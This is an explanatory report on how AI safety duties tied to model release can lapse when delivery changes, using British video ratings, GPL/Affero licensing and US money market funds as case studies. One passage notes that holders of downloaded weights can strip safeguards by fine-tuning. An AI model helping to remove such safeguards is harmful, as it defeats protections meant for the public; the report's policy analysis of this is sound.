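# AI safety rules tied to model release, and what happens when delivery changes

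## Triggers, and the ways a model reaches its users

Many legal duties on AI developers begin at a particular event, such as when a company publishes a model's files, sells access to it or puts it on the market in some country. From then on, the company must keep documents, publish a safety report or notify an authority. A rule's trigger is the event or fact that makes a legal duty begin, and its perimeter is the line between the activities or firms it covers and those it does not. Both usually rest on an assumption about the delivery model, meaning the way a model's abilities reach users. If developers start to deliver the same abilities in another way, the triggering event may never happen, or the activity may fall outside the perimeter.

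Age ratings for home video in Britain have the same structure. In the early 1980s distributors could choose whether to submit a video for rating, and smaller companies often did not. Court rulings were also inconsistent, so a film found obscene by one court might pass in another. Parliament therefore passed the Video Recordings Act in 1984, according to *The Video Recordings Act* by the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC). Since then video works, with some exemptions, have needed a rating from a government-designated authority, which for films is the BBFC. The trigger is supply on a physical carrier. Trading Standards Wales's guidance for traders lists sale, hire, exchange and loan on "DVD, Blu-ray or any other device capable of storing data electronically".

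The duty carried over from tape to DVD and Blu-ray, but not to streaming, where nobody hands over a disc. The BBFC tells distributors that films on physical media usually need a rating under the Act, while the BVA, the video industry's trade body, described the BBFC's service for online-only releases as voluntary. But the law firm CMS points out in *Media Act 2024* that on-demand services headquartered in Britain already had to follow lighter statutory rules.

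A law can attach a duty to the sale of a disc rather than to the film on it because a sale has a date, a seller and a buyer, and an inspector can walk into a shop. Lawmakers have taken much the same approach to AI by tying duties to a model's release. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) observe that a publicly available model produces evidence whether or not its maker cooperates, because users report problems, researchers run tests and journalists write about it. They trace the approach to product regulation, whose drafters assumed that firms develop a product before releasing it and that the harm comes from outside use. Other industries are regulated differently. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must send regulators their trial protocols before testing starts.

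Even critics of narrow triggers see some advantages in them. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that AI law should not favour one arrangement of suppliers over another without good reason, a principle they call value-chain neutrality. (They wrote for CERRE, a think tank, with support from Amazon and Microsoft among others.) Their example is office software, which a firm can install on a customer's machine or host in the cloud. The software does the same thing either way, but the chain of companies differs. Yet they concede that specific rules can be harder to game and easier to administer, and that small firms may struggle to apply general ones. So a narrow trigger is not necessarily a drafting mistake, because it gives firms and regulators certainty now, even though it causes problems later if delivery changes.

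### Six delivery models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most descriptions of AI release start from how widely the developer shares the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale with seven. Besides how open a model is, a regulator needs to know who could fix it if it were dangerous, and whether anyone outside the developer would notice the danger.

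| Delivery model | Who holds the weights | Who can change the model | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Everyone who downloads them | Anyone with a copy | The model itself, but not most uses of it |
| API | The provider or its cloud host | The provider; customers too, where it offers them further training | Answers to test requests |
| Chatbot | The provider or its cloud host | The provider | Answers inside the application |
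| Access for selected partners | Usually the provider | Usually the provider | What the provider or its partners disclose |
| Product built by another firm | The model's provider, or the product's maker if it runs downloaded weights | Whoever holds the weights; the product's maker controls the software around them | The product's behaviour, often without knowing which model produced it |
| Internal use | The developer | The developer's staff | Very little, unless the company discloses it |

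Downloading is the only one of these routes that nobody can undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but determined ones will find a copy elsewhere. Developers cannot make anyone install a corrected version, and people with a copy can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. A duty that begins on the day of release therefore has only one good chance to work, and any testing the law requires has to happen before that day.

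An API is an interface through which software sends requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. The provider can monitor what customers do, cut off their access, forbid some uses by contract and fix the model for everyone at once. It can also replace the model, and outsiders may notice only because the answers change. With a chatbot, the provider also keeps the weights, but outsiders have less access to the model. A tester who types into the application sees the combined effect of the model, the provider's hidden instructions and any filters, and may not be able to separate them.

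Some developers give a small group of partners access to a model before expanding access, to find faults before the public uses it. Whether giving a dozen partners access counts as a release depends on the wording of each law.

Products built by other firms are the hardest case, because several companies share control of them. Meyers and colleagues describe products with a single interface that pass each query to whichever of several models will answer it best. The product's maker may also get models through a cloud catalogue instead of directly from their developers. By their count, Google's catalogue hosted more than 130 models in late 2025 and Microsoft's more than 1,700. When such a product fails, its maker may not know the cause, and the model's developer may never hear of the failure.

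Internal use means that a developer uses its own model without offering it to outsiders. Such a model is fully closed on Solaiman's scale, but it may be the one the company uses most. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. They add that staff often work with versions trained to comply with any request, and that internal models may have permission to change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs", and gives figures on how much AI research AI now performs, how well people oversee AI agents and where the computing power goes. Anthropic chose those measures itself, so they inform the public but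 do not give a regulator an independent view.

Two techniques apply to all six delivery models. One is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. The new model's developer needs only enough of the older model's answers, not its weights, so abilities can spread from a model that never left its owner's servers.

An agent wrapper is software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in repeated steps so that it can carry out tasks. A firm that did not help train the model can write one, and the wrapped model may do things the model alone could not, such as running code or placing orders.

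### Training compute

Several AI laws do not rely on release alone. They also measure how much calculation went into the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For large language models a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the weights and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just short of 10²⁵, the level above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

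Legislators like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. More compute has tended to mean a more capable model, "with occasional surprising leaps", as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that outsiders could in principle verify the figure without learning trade secrets, and that it rises with the cost of development, so a high threshold spares start-ups and universities. The figure also stays the same when a developer moves a model from public download to an API or keeps it in-house. But compute often determines only which models a law covers, while a separate event such as release determines when the duties begin. In those cases, a change in delivery can still affect how the rule applies.

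Training compute has also become a weaker guide to capability. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the first phase of training, took 90–99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement from distillation, synthetic data and later training, which existing rules often don't count. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ since June, although it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most rivals'. That admission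 runs against the company's interest, which is some reason to believe it.

### Avoidance, drift and rules nobody can check

A rule can stop working after a change in delivery because of avoidance or drift. Avoidance is changing an activity's form to escape a rule, while drift is a rule losing coverage because practice changed for other reasons. People tend to say in both cases that companies have found a loophole, but this is only true of avoidance. For example, if a film distributor stops selling discs, its viewers get unrated films whatever its motive. The distributor is avoiding the Video Recordings Act if it stopped in order to save the rating fee, but the change is drift if it stopped because its customers had thrown out their DVD players.

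Internet telephony is a good example of drift. In 2002 the EU defined an "electronic communications service" as one that wholly or mainly conveys signals over networks, with the ordinary telephone in mind. Skype and its competitors then sold calls through software that ran over another company's internet connection. The obvious attraction was cheap calls, regardless of the EU's definition. Meyers and colleagues describe how these services stayed free of duties that telephone companies bore for offering much the same thing, and how complaints about this continued until the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 removed the distinction. Their account slightly overstates the gap, because in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that SkypeOut, the paid service for calling ordinary telephone numbers, did fall under the old definition. By then the argument mattered much less, since traditional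 telephony was dying out.

A firm's motive for changing how it delivers a model is hard to prove, and deliberate avoidance can mix with drift. A firm may adopt a new form of delivery because customers want it, discover that a costly duty no longer applies, and then resist every attempt to restore the duty. Evidence of avoidance would be a change made soon after the rule took effect, internal documents that discuss the rule, or a form of business that would make no commercial sense without the rule. If there is no such evidence, it is safer to call the change drift.

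A rule can also fail when it still applies to an activity but the regulator cannot see that activity. Compute thresholds already have this problem. Heim and Koessler describe how compute could be verified, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the other jurisdiction it examines all rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Internal use is even harder to check. A regulator must normally establish that a company falls under the law before it can demand documents, and Kwon and Casper point out that the facts needed to establish this, such as compute, capabilities and uses, are in the company's own files.

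Doubt about what the law covers is a separate problem from a regulator's difficulty in finding out what companies are doing. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's Act covers internal use. Even if a court settled that question, European officials would still not know which models each company was running internally. A better definition can correct drift and make avoidance harder, but it doesn't help a regulator that lacks inspectors, a register of developers, or company employees willing to talk.

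### Questions for each case

Five questions let us compare cases as different as software licences and bank loans. The British video example, which is not quite finished, shows what an answer looks like.

1. **What was the trigger?** Supply of a film on a physical carrier.
2. **What changed, and why?** Viewers took to streaming, apparently for convenience, so this is drift. CMS, in *All things VoD Code*, cites government data in which 85% of viewers use an on-demand service each month and 67% watch live television. (The figures compare streaming with broadcasting; they do not count discs.)
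3. **Who noticed?** The government, at least by the time it had those data, which CMS gives as the reason for new legislation.
4. **How long did the repair take?** Parliament passed the Media Act in 2024. The UK government's *Statement on designation of Tier 1 video on demand VoD services* describes the 2026 regulations that designate the largest services for stricter supervision. The communications regulator published its draft standards in Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) that May and took comments until August, some four decades after the original Act.
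5. **What did the repair miss?** Services below the government's viewership threshold, unless they belong to a public broadcaster's remit. Nor did Parliament simply extend the 1984 duty to streams. Ofcom instead reviews whether each service's mix of age ratings, warnings, parental controls and age checks protects its audience adequately.

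## The GNU General Public License and software run as a service

Free-software programmers ran into this problem long before anyone regulated AI, and they documented it well. The main duty in their best-known licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), applies when someone hands over a copy of a program. Then software moved onto servers, where people use a program without receiving a copy. Because the GPL is a private licence, its authors could rewrite it without legislation. Even so, a remedy took seven years from the first talks to the finished version, and software authors were free to ignore it.

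### Copyleft and the duty to share source

Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit. They usually ship object code, the translated form that a computer runs. Someone who has only the object code can use the program but can't realistically change it. Copyright law also forbids copying or adapting a program without the owner's permission.

Copyleft makes that permission conditional. The owner lets everyone copy, change and sell the program, but anyone who passes on a modified version must put it under the same licence and make the source available. A distributor who breaks this condition loses the permission, and the owner can sue for copyright infringement. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Richard Stallman founded in 1985, wrote the GPL to work this way.

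Version 2 of the GPL dates from June 1991, and its text appears in SPDX's catalogue of standard licences as *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*. Under section 2(b), anyone who distributes or publishes a modified version must license all of it, free of charge, to all third parties on the GPL's terms. Under section 3, a company that sells object code must either enclose the source code or include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it for no more than the cost of copying. Section 0 says the licence covers only copying, distribution and modification, and that "the act of running the Program is not restricted".

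Now suppose a company modifies a GPL program and runs it on its own server. Customers send requests over the internet, and the server sends back results. The company has modified the program, which the GPL permits, and has run it, which the GPL leaves alone. It has not given anybody a copy, so neither section 2(b) nor section 3 applies, and it can keep its changes secret however many people use them. (If its web page sends GPL-covered JavaScript to a visitor's browser, that is a copy, and the company owes the source of that part.)

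The FSF reached the same conclusion in its *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL*, where it treats the hosted program as a special case of modifying software for one's own use. The FSF also says that a company can install a modified program throughout its own offices without having to release the source, but that giving copies to contractors for use elsewhere counts as distribution. In its answer on hosting, the FSF conceded that a server open to the public is "hardly 'private' use" and that requiring the source to be released there would be legitimate, but it did not yet have wording for such a requirement.

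Critics called this the "ASP loophole", after application service providers, as firms that hosted software for customers were then called. Bradley Kuhn, who ran the FSF in the early 2000s, thinks the name is wrong. According to the abstract of his talk *The Affero GPLv3* (Southern California Linux Expo, 2013), hosting "just wasn't an issue that was pertinent" in 1991. The FSF published version 2 about two months before Tim Berners-Lee announced the World Wide Web to the public, which supports his view. The FSF could have imagined the case, because people had used programs on distant computers through terminals since the 1960s, but public services built on modified free software were not yet a business.

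The original gap was therefore a case of drift, though some avoidance came later. One small engineering firm had modified GPL software for in-house use and did not want to reveal its improvements. Its customers suggested that it sell access through a web page instead of selling copies, because the GPL would then impose no obligations on it.

### The first Affero licence

Henry Poole, a software entrepreneur, began discussing the problem with Stallman in 2000. The next year he founded Affero, whose web service let people rate each other's contributions and give to charities. Poole wanted to publish his source code and stop anyone else from hosting an improved version without publishing that version's source too.

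Kuhn (2007), in *stet and AGPLv3*, describes how the remedy came about. On 8 January 2002 he spent a day at MIT with Stallman and Eben Moglen, the FSF's lawyer, talking about a new version of the GPL, and hosting was a key item. A duty on running a program would have broken the promise in section 0. A few days later, on the telephone with Moglen, Kuhn pointed out that the GPL already restricted some modifications, because section 2(c) stops people from removing the copyright and warranty notices that an interactive program displays. The licence could restrict one more. If a program had a feature that gave users its own source code, nobody who modified the program could take that feature out. (Kuhn complains that Moglen later claimed the idea.)

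Affero published its licence in March 2002 with the FSF's support. In the FSF's *Free Software Foundation Announces Support of the Affero General Public License* (2002), Poole said he needed a licence that would "weld the virtual door open". The new clause, section 2(d) of SPDX's *Affero General Public License v1.0*, applies only if the program is meant for use over a network and the version received already let users request the complete source. Anyone who modifies such a program must keep that feature and offer every network user the modified version's source by HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use.

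The clause had obvious weaknesses. It protected only authors who had built a download feature, and it named a single protocol. Two days after the announcement, Cavalier (2002), in *Affero GPL. Big loophole?*, pointed out another weakness, that the modifier had to offer an opportunity to request the source, but the clause did not expressly require anyone to send it.

### Why version 3 left hosting out

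The FSF meant to put the Affero clause into the next version of the GPL. Section 9 of the Affero licence allowed developers to move modified programs to GPL version 3 if that version contained substantially equivalent terms, but version 3 did not contain them.

The revision opened in January 2006 with a conference at MIT. Moglen (2013) counts 2,635 public comments on four drafts over nearly 19 months in *A History of the GPLv3 Revision Process*. Four committees with 87 invited members also took part, one of them representing commercial distributors and users. Few legislatures consult as widely on a text of that length, so ignorance cannot explain the result.

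From the first draft, the FSF declined to put a requirement for hosted software into the GPL itself. Its *Rationale for 1st discussion draft* (2006) explained that people held strong and opposing views, and that the FSF did not want to divide free software developers from users. The FSF also wrote that no change in computing since 1991 called for a radical change to the licence. It was more worried about software patents and digital locks on copyrighted works. As a compromise, the draft let individual authors attach an Affero-style condition to code they added and still combine that code with GPL software.

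By the second draft this option was clause 7(b)4, and few people liked it. Writing for the FSF in *GPLv3 and Software as a Service*, Smith (2007) supported the goal but not the execution. The clause could require people to keep a particular way of delivering source code, and he asked what would happen if someone adapted the program to a protocol such as DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, which does not really support sending files.

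The FSF's rationale for the third draft, from March 2007, describes two camps. Many commercial users had always opposed a compulsory clause, but the FSF was surprised that they also opposed an optional one. Their software suppliers did too, as did some free-software developers, who had ethical as well as practical objections. Some of the opposition came from a mistaken belief that one Affero-style component would impose its condition on the whole program. Many critics also feared that many slightly different conditions would appear, with unpredictable commercial effects. The other camp consisted of developers who wanted a hosting duty, preferably in the GPL itself. The FSF decided that no redraft could satisfy both camps. It called a compulsory clause "too drastic", deleted the optional one and promised a separate licence for code that developers could combine with code under GPL version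 3.

It is less clear whose objections counted most. *FSF releases GNU Affero GPL addressing SaaS*, a post on the blog site of the FSF's European sister organisation, reports that most of the developers who commented strongly opposed putting the duty in the GPL. *All OSS Developers Are Equal* (2008), by the law firm Willkie, offers another explanation, suggesting that the FSF needed every ally it could get during the drafting, including Google, which used a great deal of GPL software on its own servers. This is a guess, which the firm qualifies with "most likely". The FSF's account confirms the commercial opposition but does not single out Google.

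The FSF also had little power to impose a strict rule. Many programs are offered under "version 2 or any later version" of the GPL, and the FSF explains in its FAQ that people can always keep using such a program under version 2. A stricter version 3 would bind them only for later releases, and only if developers chose to issue those under version 3 alone. In its third-draft rationale, the FSF made a similar argument about patents, that strict terms would cover few patents if they drove patent-holding companies away from distributing GPL software. The same argument applies to hosting, though the FSF did not make it there.

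Version 3, released on 29 June 2007, replaced "distribute" with "convey" because the legal meaning of "distribute" differs from country to country. Conveying a program means enabling others to make or receive copies. The definition excludes "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" where no copy is transferred. The GPL had not covered hosting in 1991 because nobody thought it mattered, and version 3 made that exclusion explicit.

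Version 3 even made hosting easier in one respect. A company may give its modified program to a contractor that runs it exclusively on the company's behalf, without having to provide the source code to anyone. Under version 2, the FSF had treated giving copies to outside contractors as distribution. The change suited firms that were starting to rent servers from cloud providers.

### Section 13 of the Affero GPL

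The FSF published the separate licence, the GNU Affero General Public License version 3, on 19 November 2007. Apart from its name and preamble, it is essentially GPL version 3 with one more paragraph, in section 13. According to SPDX's *GNU Affero General Public License v3.0*, anyone who modifies the program must make the modified version "prominently offer" its source, free of charge, to all users who interact with it remotely through a network. This duty no longer depends on whether the original author built a download feature, and the source can be provided by any customary means of copying software.

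In its *Rationale for the second draft of the GNU Affero GPL version 3* (2007), the FSF explained why it kept the phrase about remote interaction broad. Commenters had worried that the phrase would cover mail servers and other software that people rarely notice they are using, as well as web pages. The FSF replied that it intended this. It argued that nobody had foreseen the web as a way of using programs, and that a list of existing kinds of interaction would invite loopholes or go out of date. It also made sure that the source would include the libraries a program needs, since a company could otherwise hide its changes in one of them.

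The duty still arises only when someone modifies the program. Under section 9 of the licence, anyone can receive or run a copy without accepting its terms, so a firm that hosts the program unmodified owes its users nothing. This follows from Kuhn's original solution, which placed a condition on changing the program but not on running it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which certifies open-source licences, approved the Affero GPL on 3 March 2008, according to OSI's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3*.

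### One program under four licences

Suppose a company takes a program for publishing photo albums and adds face search. The table shows what the company must do in four situations. The last column covers the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which the database company MongoDB wrote in 2018.

| What the company does | GPLv2 | GPLv3 | Affero GPLv3 | SSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells its modified version on disc | Source of the modified version, with the disc or by written offer | Much the same | As GPLv3; the program must also offer its source to people who use it over a network | As GPLv3 |
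| Hosts the original program, unmodified | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Source of the program and of the software used to run the service, to everyone |
| Hosts its modified version | Nothing | Nothing | Source of the modified version, to every remote user | As for the original, with the company's changes included |
| Uses its modified version only in-house | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing to outsiders; staff who use it over a network can probably ask for the source | Nothing |

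The four licences have almost the same effect when the company sells the program on disc, since each gives the customer a right to the source code of the face search. If the company stops selling discs and runs the same program on a website, the customer keeps that right under the Affero GPL and the SSPL but loses it under both versions of the GPL.

The in-house entry for the Affero GPL is the least certain. Section 13 refers to "all users", which in the ordinary sense includes an employee who opens the program in a browser. A company could argue that its staff act on its behalf and that the company is the only real user. Under either reading, the company does not have to offer the source code to the public.

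People disagree most about hosting the unmodified program. A large cloud provider can charge thousands of customers to use an Affero-licensed program without sharing any source code, as long as it does not modify the program and writes its billing, backup and monitoring tools as separate software.

### Who adopted the Affero GPL

At first, very few projects used the Affero GPL. The analyst firm RedMonk published figures from Ohloh, a directory of open-source projects, that list 102,645 projects under the GPL and 1,189 under GPL version 3, compared with 110 under the Affero GPL and 49 under its version 3. That is roughly one Affero project for every 650 GPL projects. RedMonk's post mentions a program called Laconica, which had that name only in 2008 and 2009, so the figures date from about then, when the licence was hardly two years old.

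Later figures are higher but still small. In March 2015 the code-hosting site GitHub reported that about 1% of its licensed projects used Affero GPL version 3, compared with about 13% for GPL version 2 and 9% for GPL version 3. Project counts are limited evidence, because they give an abandoned student exercise the same weight as a widely used database.

Kuhn was disappointed by who used the licence as well as by how many did. In the 2013 abstract he complained that its most common users were companies engaged in "proprietary relicensing". Such a company owns all the copyright in its program, publishes it under the strictest copyleft licence it can find, and sells a separate licence to customers who don't want to share their changes. Customers will pay more for the separate licence when the free one is stricter. Kuhn considered this a corrupted use, and named GNU MediaGoblin, a media-sharing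 program, as a project that used the licence as intended.

Other companies avoided the licence altogether. Smith had written in 2007 that firms wanting to avoid the condition could "just blacklist the AGPL". Google did so, and its published policy forbids staff to use AGPL-licensed code. The ban covers far more than section 13, which applies only to modified programs. A company with thousands of engineers may find it easier to prohibit a licence than to track which programs they have modified.

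### MongoDB, Elastic and Redis

MongoDB had published its database under the Affero GPL for years. On 16 October 2018 it moved all new versions, including later fixes to old ones, to the SSPL (MongoDB, 2018). The company's *Server Side Public License FAQ* attributes the change to confusion in the market over when section 13 applies and how much it covers. In asking the OSI to approve the new licence, Eliot Horowitz, MongoDB's chief technology officer, argued that the Affero GPL had not given some of the largest users enough legal incentive to comply or contribute. *Understanding MongoDB's New Copyleft Open Source License* (2018), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, describes the change as an apparent response to users who had designed their services to avoid sharing modifications. If so, those users were deliberately avoiding the terms of a licence that the FSF had written to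 end the earlier drift.

The SSPL changes when a provider must publish code and how much it must publish. The duty applies whenever someone offers the program's functions to third parties as a service, whether or not they have modified the program. According to Inside Global Tech, that includes a service whose value comes entirely or primarily from the program, so a provider cannot avoid the duty by putting its own software between the customer and the database. The provider must publish, under the SSPL, everything another person would need to run the same service, such as its management, backup and monitoring software. In the copy of the licence at ScanCode LicenseDB, even the permission to run the program, previously unlimited, is "subject to section 13".

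Few cloud providers could comply with the SSPL, because parts of their systems belong to other people or carry licences that are incompatible with it. In practice, they must either buy a commercial licence from MongoDB or stop offering its database. The OSI never approved the SSPL, and MongoDB withdrew its application in March 2019, after Horowitz had revised the text once. In the discussion, under the heading *Approval* (2018), he conceded that a licence meant to still apply as technology changes could not also remove every doubt about what counts as a service.

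The Linux distributions Debian, Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux dropped MongoDB's database because of the change, according to WordDisk's *Server Side Public License*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. In January 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, its own database, which accepts the same commands as MongoDB's. A copyright licence covers particular code, so it doesn't restrict a competitor who writes different code to do the same job. MongoDB also couldn't revoke the licence on versions released before the change, which stay under the Affero GPL.

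Two other companies followed. Both had used permissive licences, which let people distribute modified copies while keeping their changes secret. Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, announced in January 2021 that it would offer new versions under the SSPL or a licence of its own. Amazon took the last permissively licensed version and developed it separately as OpenSearch. Redis, a database company, made a similar change in March 2024. Within days the Linux Foundation launched a rival version called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

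Both companies later partly reversed their license changes by adding the Affero GPL as an option, Elastic in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025. By then their largest competitors were using the rival versions and had little reason to return. The Affero GPL does not stop a cloud provider from hosting an unmodified program, so its terms protect these companies less than the SSPL's do. But it has the OSI's approval, which many customers and distributions require, and big companies' reluctance to use software under the Affero GPL provides some of the same protection.

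### A loophole or a limit

Kuhn believes that hosting has made copyleft ineffective for software that people use over a network. In the 2013 abstract, he argues that the gap makes the GPL effectively equivalent to permissive licences such as BSD. A programmer who chose the GPL expected to receive other people's improvements in return, but a hosting company can use and improve the code without sharing its changes. Users are also worse off because they cannot study or change the software they rely on most.

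RedMonk's analyst replied that hosted services still need operating systems and browsers, which companies still distribute. Linux supports both men's arguments. It is under GPL version 2, so a manufacturer that sells a phone or router with a modified Linux inside must make the source available to its customers. A company that runs a modified Linux in its own data centre has no such obligation, even if a billion people use the services on top of it. Copyleft has lost most of its force for servers, though not for devices, and the GPL's drafters had no influence over how much computing would move from devices to servers.

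On the opposing view, the GPL's requirements are limited in the right way. Anyone, whether a hobbyist, a hospital or a company with an unfinished idea, should be able to change a program for their own purposes without publishing the result. The FSF calls this freedom essential, and according to the European post on the Affero GPL, the subject was controversial because of privacy.

Stallman later argued, in his 2010 essay *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, that people who do their computing on someone else's server lose control of that computing, and that receiving the server's source code does not restore their control. They could run their own copy elsewhere, but the operator still decides what happens on the original server. Even a perfectly drafted requirement to share source code would therefore do less for the user of a hosted program than for someone who has a copy on disc.

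The privacy argument is a good defence of the table's in-house row but a poor one of the row for hosting a modified version. The FSF had acknowledged that a public server is hardly private use. A licence can separate the two cases, and the Affero GPL largely does. The FSF left public hosting out of GPL version 3 mainly because its supporters disagreed and it could not compel them to adopt a stricter text.

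## Money market funds and "nonbank banks": escaping the definition of a bank

American bank regulators can compel a bank to do many things, but Congress decides which firms count as banks. The Free Software Foundation had the opposite problem, because it could rewrite its licence but could not make anybody adopt the new version. In the 1970s and 1980s, money market funds and "nonbank banks" offered the public something close to banking while staying outside the legal definition of a bank.

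Banks get special rules because they take deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment and lend most of the money for years. That works while only a few customers want their money on the same day. If many fear that the bank will fail, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and the bank has to sell its loans at a loss to pay them. Such a run can ruin a sound bank. American law therefore gave banks deposit insurance and access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In return, banks had to admit inspectors, hold part of their deposits in reserve and obey a limit on the interest they paid. Companies that owned banks also faced limits on their other businesses.

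### Regulation Q and the small saver

The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw without notice, and required the Federal Reserve to cap interest on savings. The cap became known as Regulation Q. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) traces the cap to a theory that banks in the 1920s had competed too hard for deposits and then bought risky assets to cover the cost. Historians now doubt that this was the main weakness. The cap hardly mattered for three decades. In 1936, for example, banks could pay up to 2.5% on savings, while Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt, generally paid less than 0.25%.

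By 1966 Treasury bills paid nearly 5%. That year Congress extended the cap on deposit interest to savings banks and savings and loan associations, together called thrifts, which lent mostly for housing. Savers could buy Treasury bills instead, but from 1969 the minimum purchase was $10,000, and most other short-term debt cost at least $25,000. Cook and Duffield, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, pointed out in *Money Market Mutual Funds* (1979) that people with less than $10,000 had almost nowhere to put short-term savings except a capped account.

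Money market funds gave savers another place to put their money. A money market fund pools investors' money and buys only short-term debt, such as Treasury bills, large bank certificates of deposit and commercial paper, which is short-term borrowing by big companies. Most funds accepted first investments of $500 to $5,000, and most let investors write cheques for $500 or more.

Take a saver with $5,000 in 1979. A thrift could pay at most 5.5% on an ordinary savings account, or $275 a year. Three-month Treasury bills averaged about 10%, and a typical fund kept about 0.55% of assets for its expenses. A fund that held only such bills would have paid the saver about $470, nearly $200 more. (Consumer prices rose by about 11% that year, so the saver lost purchasing power either way, but far less of it in the fund.)

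The funds grew whenever the gap between market rates and the cap widened. The figures below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service (1982), but those for 1978 come from testimony by Partee (1980), a Federal Reserve governor. Partee said the funds held nearly $50 billion after growing almost fivefold in about a year.

| End of year | Fund assets ($ billion) | Accounts (million) |
|---|---|---|
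| 1974 | 1.7 | not available |
| 1975 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 1976 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 1977 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| 1978 | about 10 | about 0.5 |
| 1979 | 45.2 | 2.3 |
| 1980 | 74.4 | 4.7 |
| 1981 | 182 | 7.6 (in June) |
| 1982 | 210.9, after a peak above 230 | 12.9 (in September) |

By the end of 1981 the funds were more than twice the size of all American credit unions.

Bankers asked whether this was legal, since the 1933 Act also barred firms outside banking from taking deposits. In a 1979 reply to one of them, the Bowery Savings Bank, the Justice Department called the cheque-writing a "formality", according to Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025). Fund investors were shareholders, who bore any loss in the value of the fund's investments, while a depositor is a creditor whom the bank owes a fixed sum. This was legally correct, but the funds did everything they could to keep each share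 worth exactly $1.00 so that investors would never notice the difference.

It is harder to say whether the funds were avoidance or drift. Federal Reserve History calls them largely a workaround, but Cook and Duffield found that small savers shut out of the market explained only part of the growth. Many individual investors had enough money to buy Treasury bills directly, and bank trust departments used the funds because a large pool is cheaper to run than a small one. Cook and Duffield inferred that individuals would keep using the funds even without the cap, and they were right. Hiltgen (2024), writing for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment funds, reports that the funds grew from $2.2 trillion to $6.2 trillion over the previous two decades, long after the cap had gone. A business that exists only to escape a rule should shrink when the rule disappears,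 so the cap explains why the funds started but not why they lasted.

### Lifting the cap

Regulators could have brought the funds under the cap or lifted the cap on banks. Henderson argues in *To Regulate or Not to Regulate* that they narrowed their choices in 1976, when they first considered limiting the funds and decided not to. By 1980, restrictions would have angered millions of account holders. Partee told Congress that the Federal Reserve preferred to phase out the cap.

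Large banks wanted repeal, while many small banks, thrifts, estate agents and builders opposed it because thrifts used low-interest deposits to make cheap housing loans. The treatment of small savers decided the outcome. Senator William Proxmire called the system "discrimination against small savers", and President Carter asked for repeal in May 1979.

Congress first passed the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980, which scheduled the end of the cap on savings rates for 1986 and let banks and thrifts across the country offer individuals interest-bearing accounts with cheque-like payments. Market rates were well above 10%, and 1986 was too late for savers, so the Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 created a new insured account on which banks and thrifts could pay market rates at once. Money moved into it from the funds as soon as it opened that December, which explains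 the drop at the end of the table. Businesses had to wait until 2011 for Congress to repeal the ban on interest on demand deposits.

Neither law required the funds to hold reserves against sudden withdrawals the way banks did. Volcker (1981), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a House subcommittee that the funds had grown by more than $100 billion since the end of 1978. According to Federal Reserve History, he also testified that there was "a clear logical case for closing a gap" by extending reserve requirements to them. He was concerned more with controlling the money supply than with the danger of runs. The funds and the SEC replied that funds differed enough from banks not to need reserves, and Congress agreed.

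Yet the Federal Reserve had already imposed something similar. From March to July 1980, each fund had to deposit 15% of any increase in its assets with the Fed, without interest. The Credit Control Act of 1969 allowed this once the president had decided that inflation required controls. The act covered an activity, "any or all extensions of credit", whoever made them, so it applied to the funds immediately, though only as an emergency measure.

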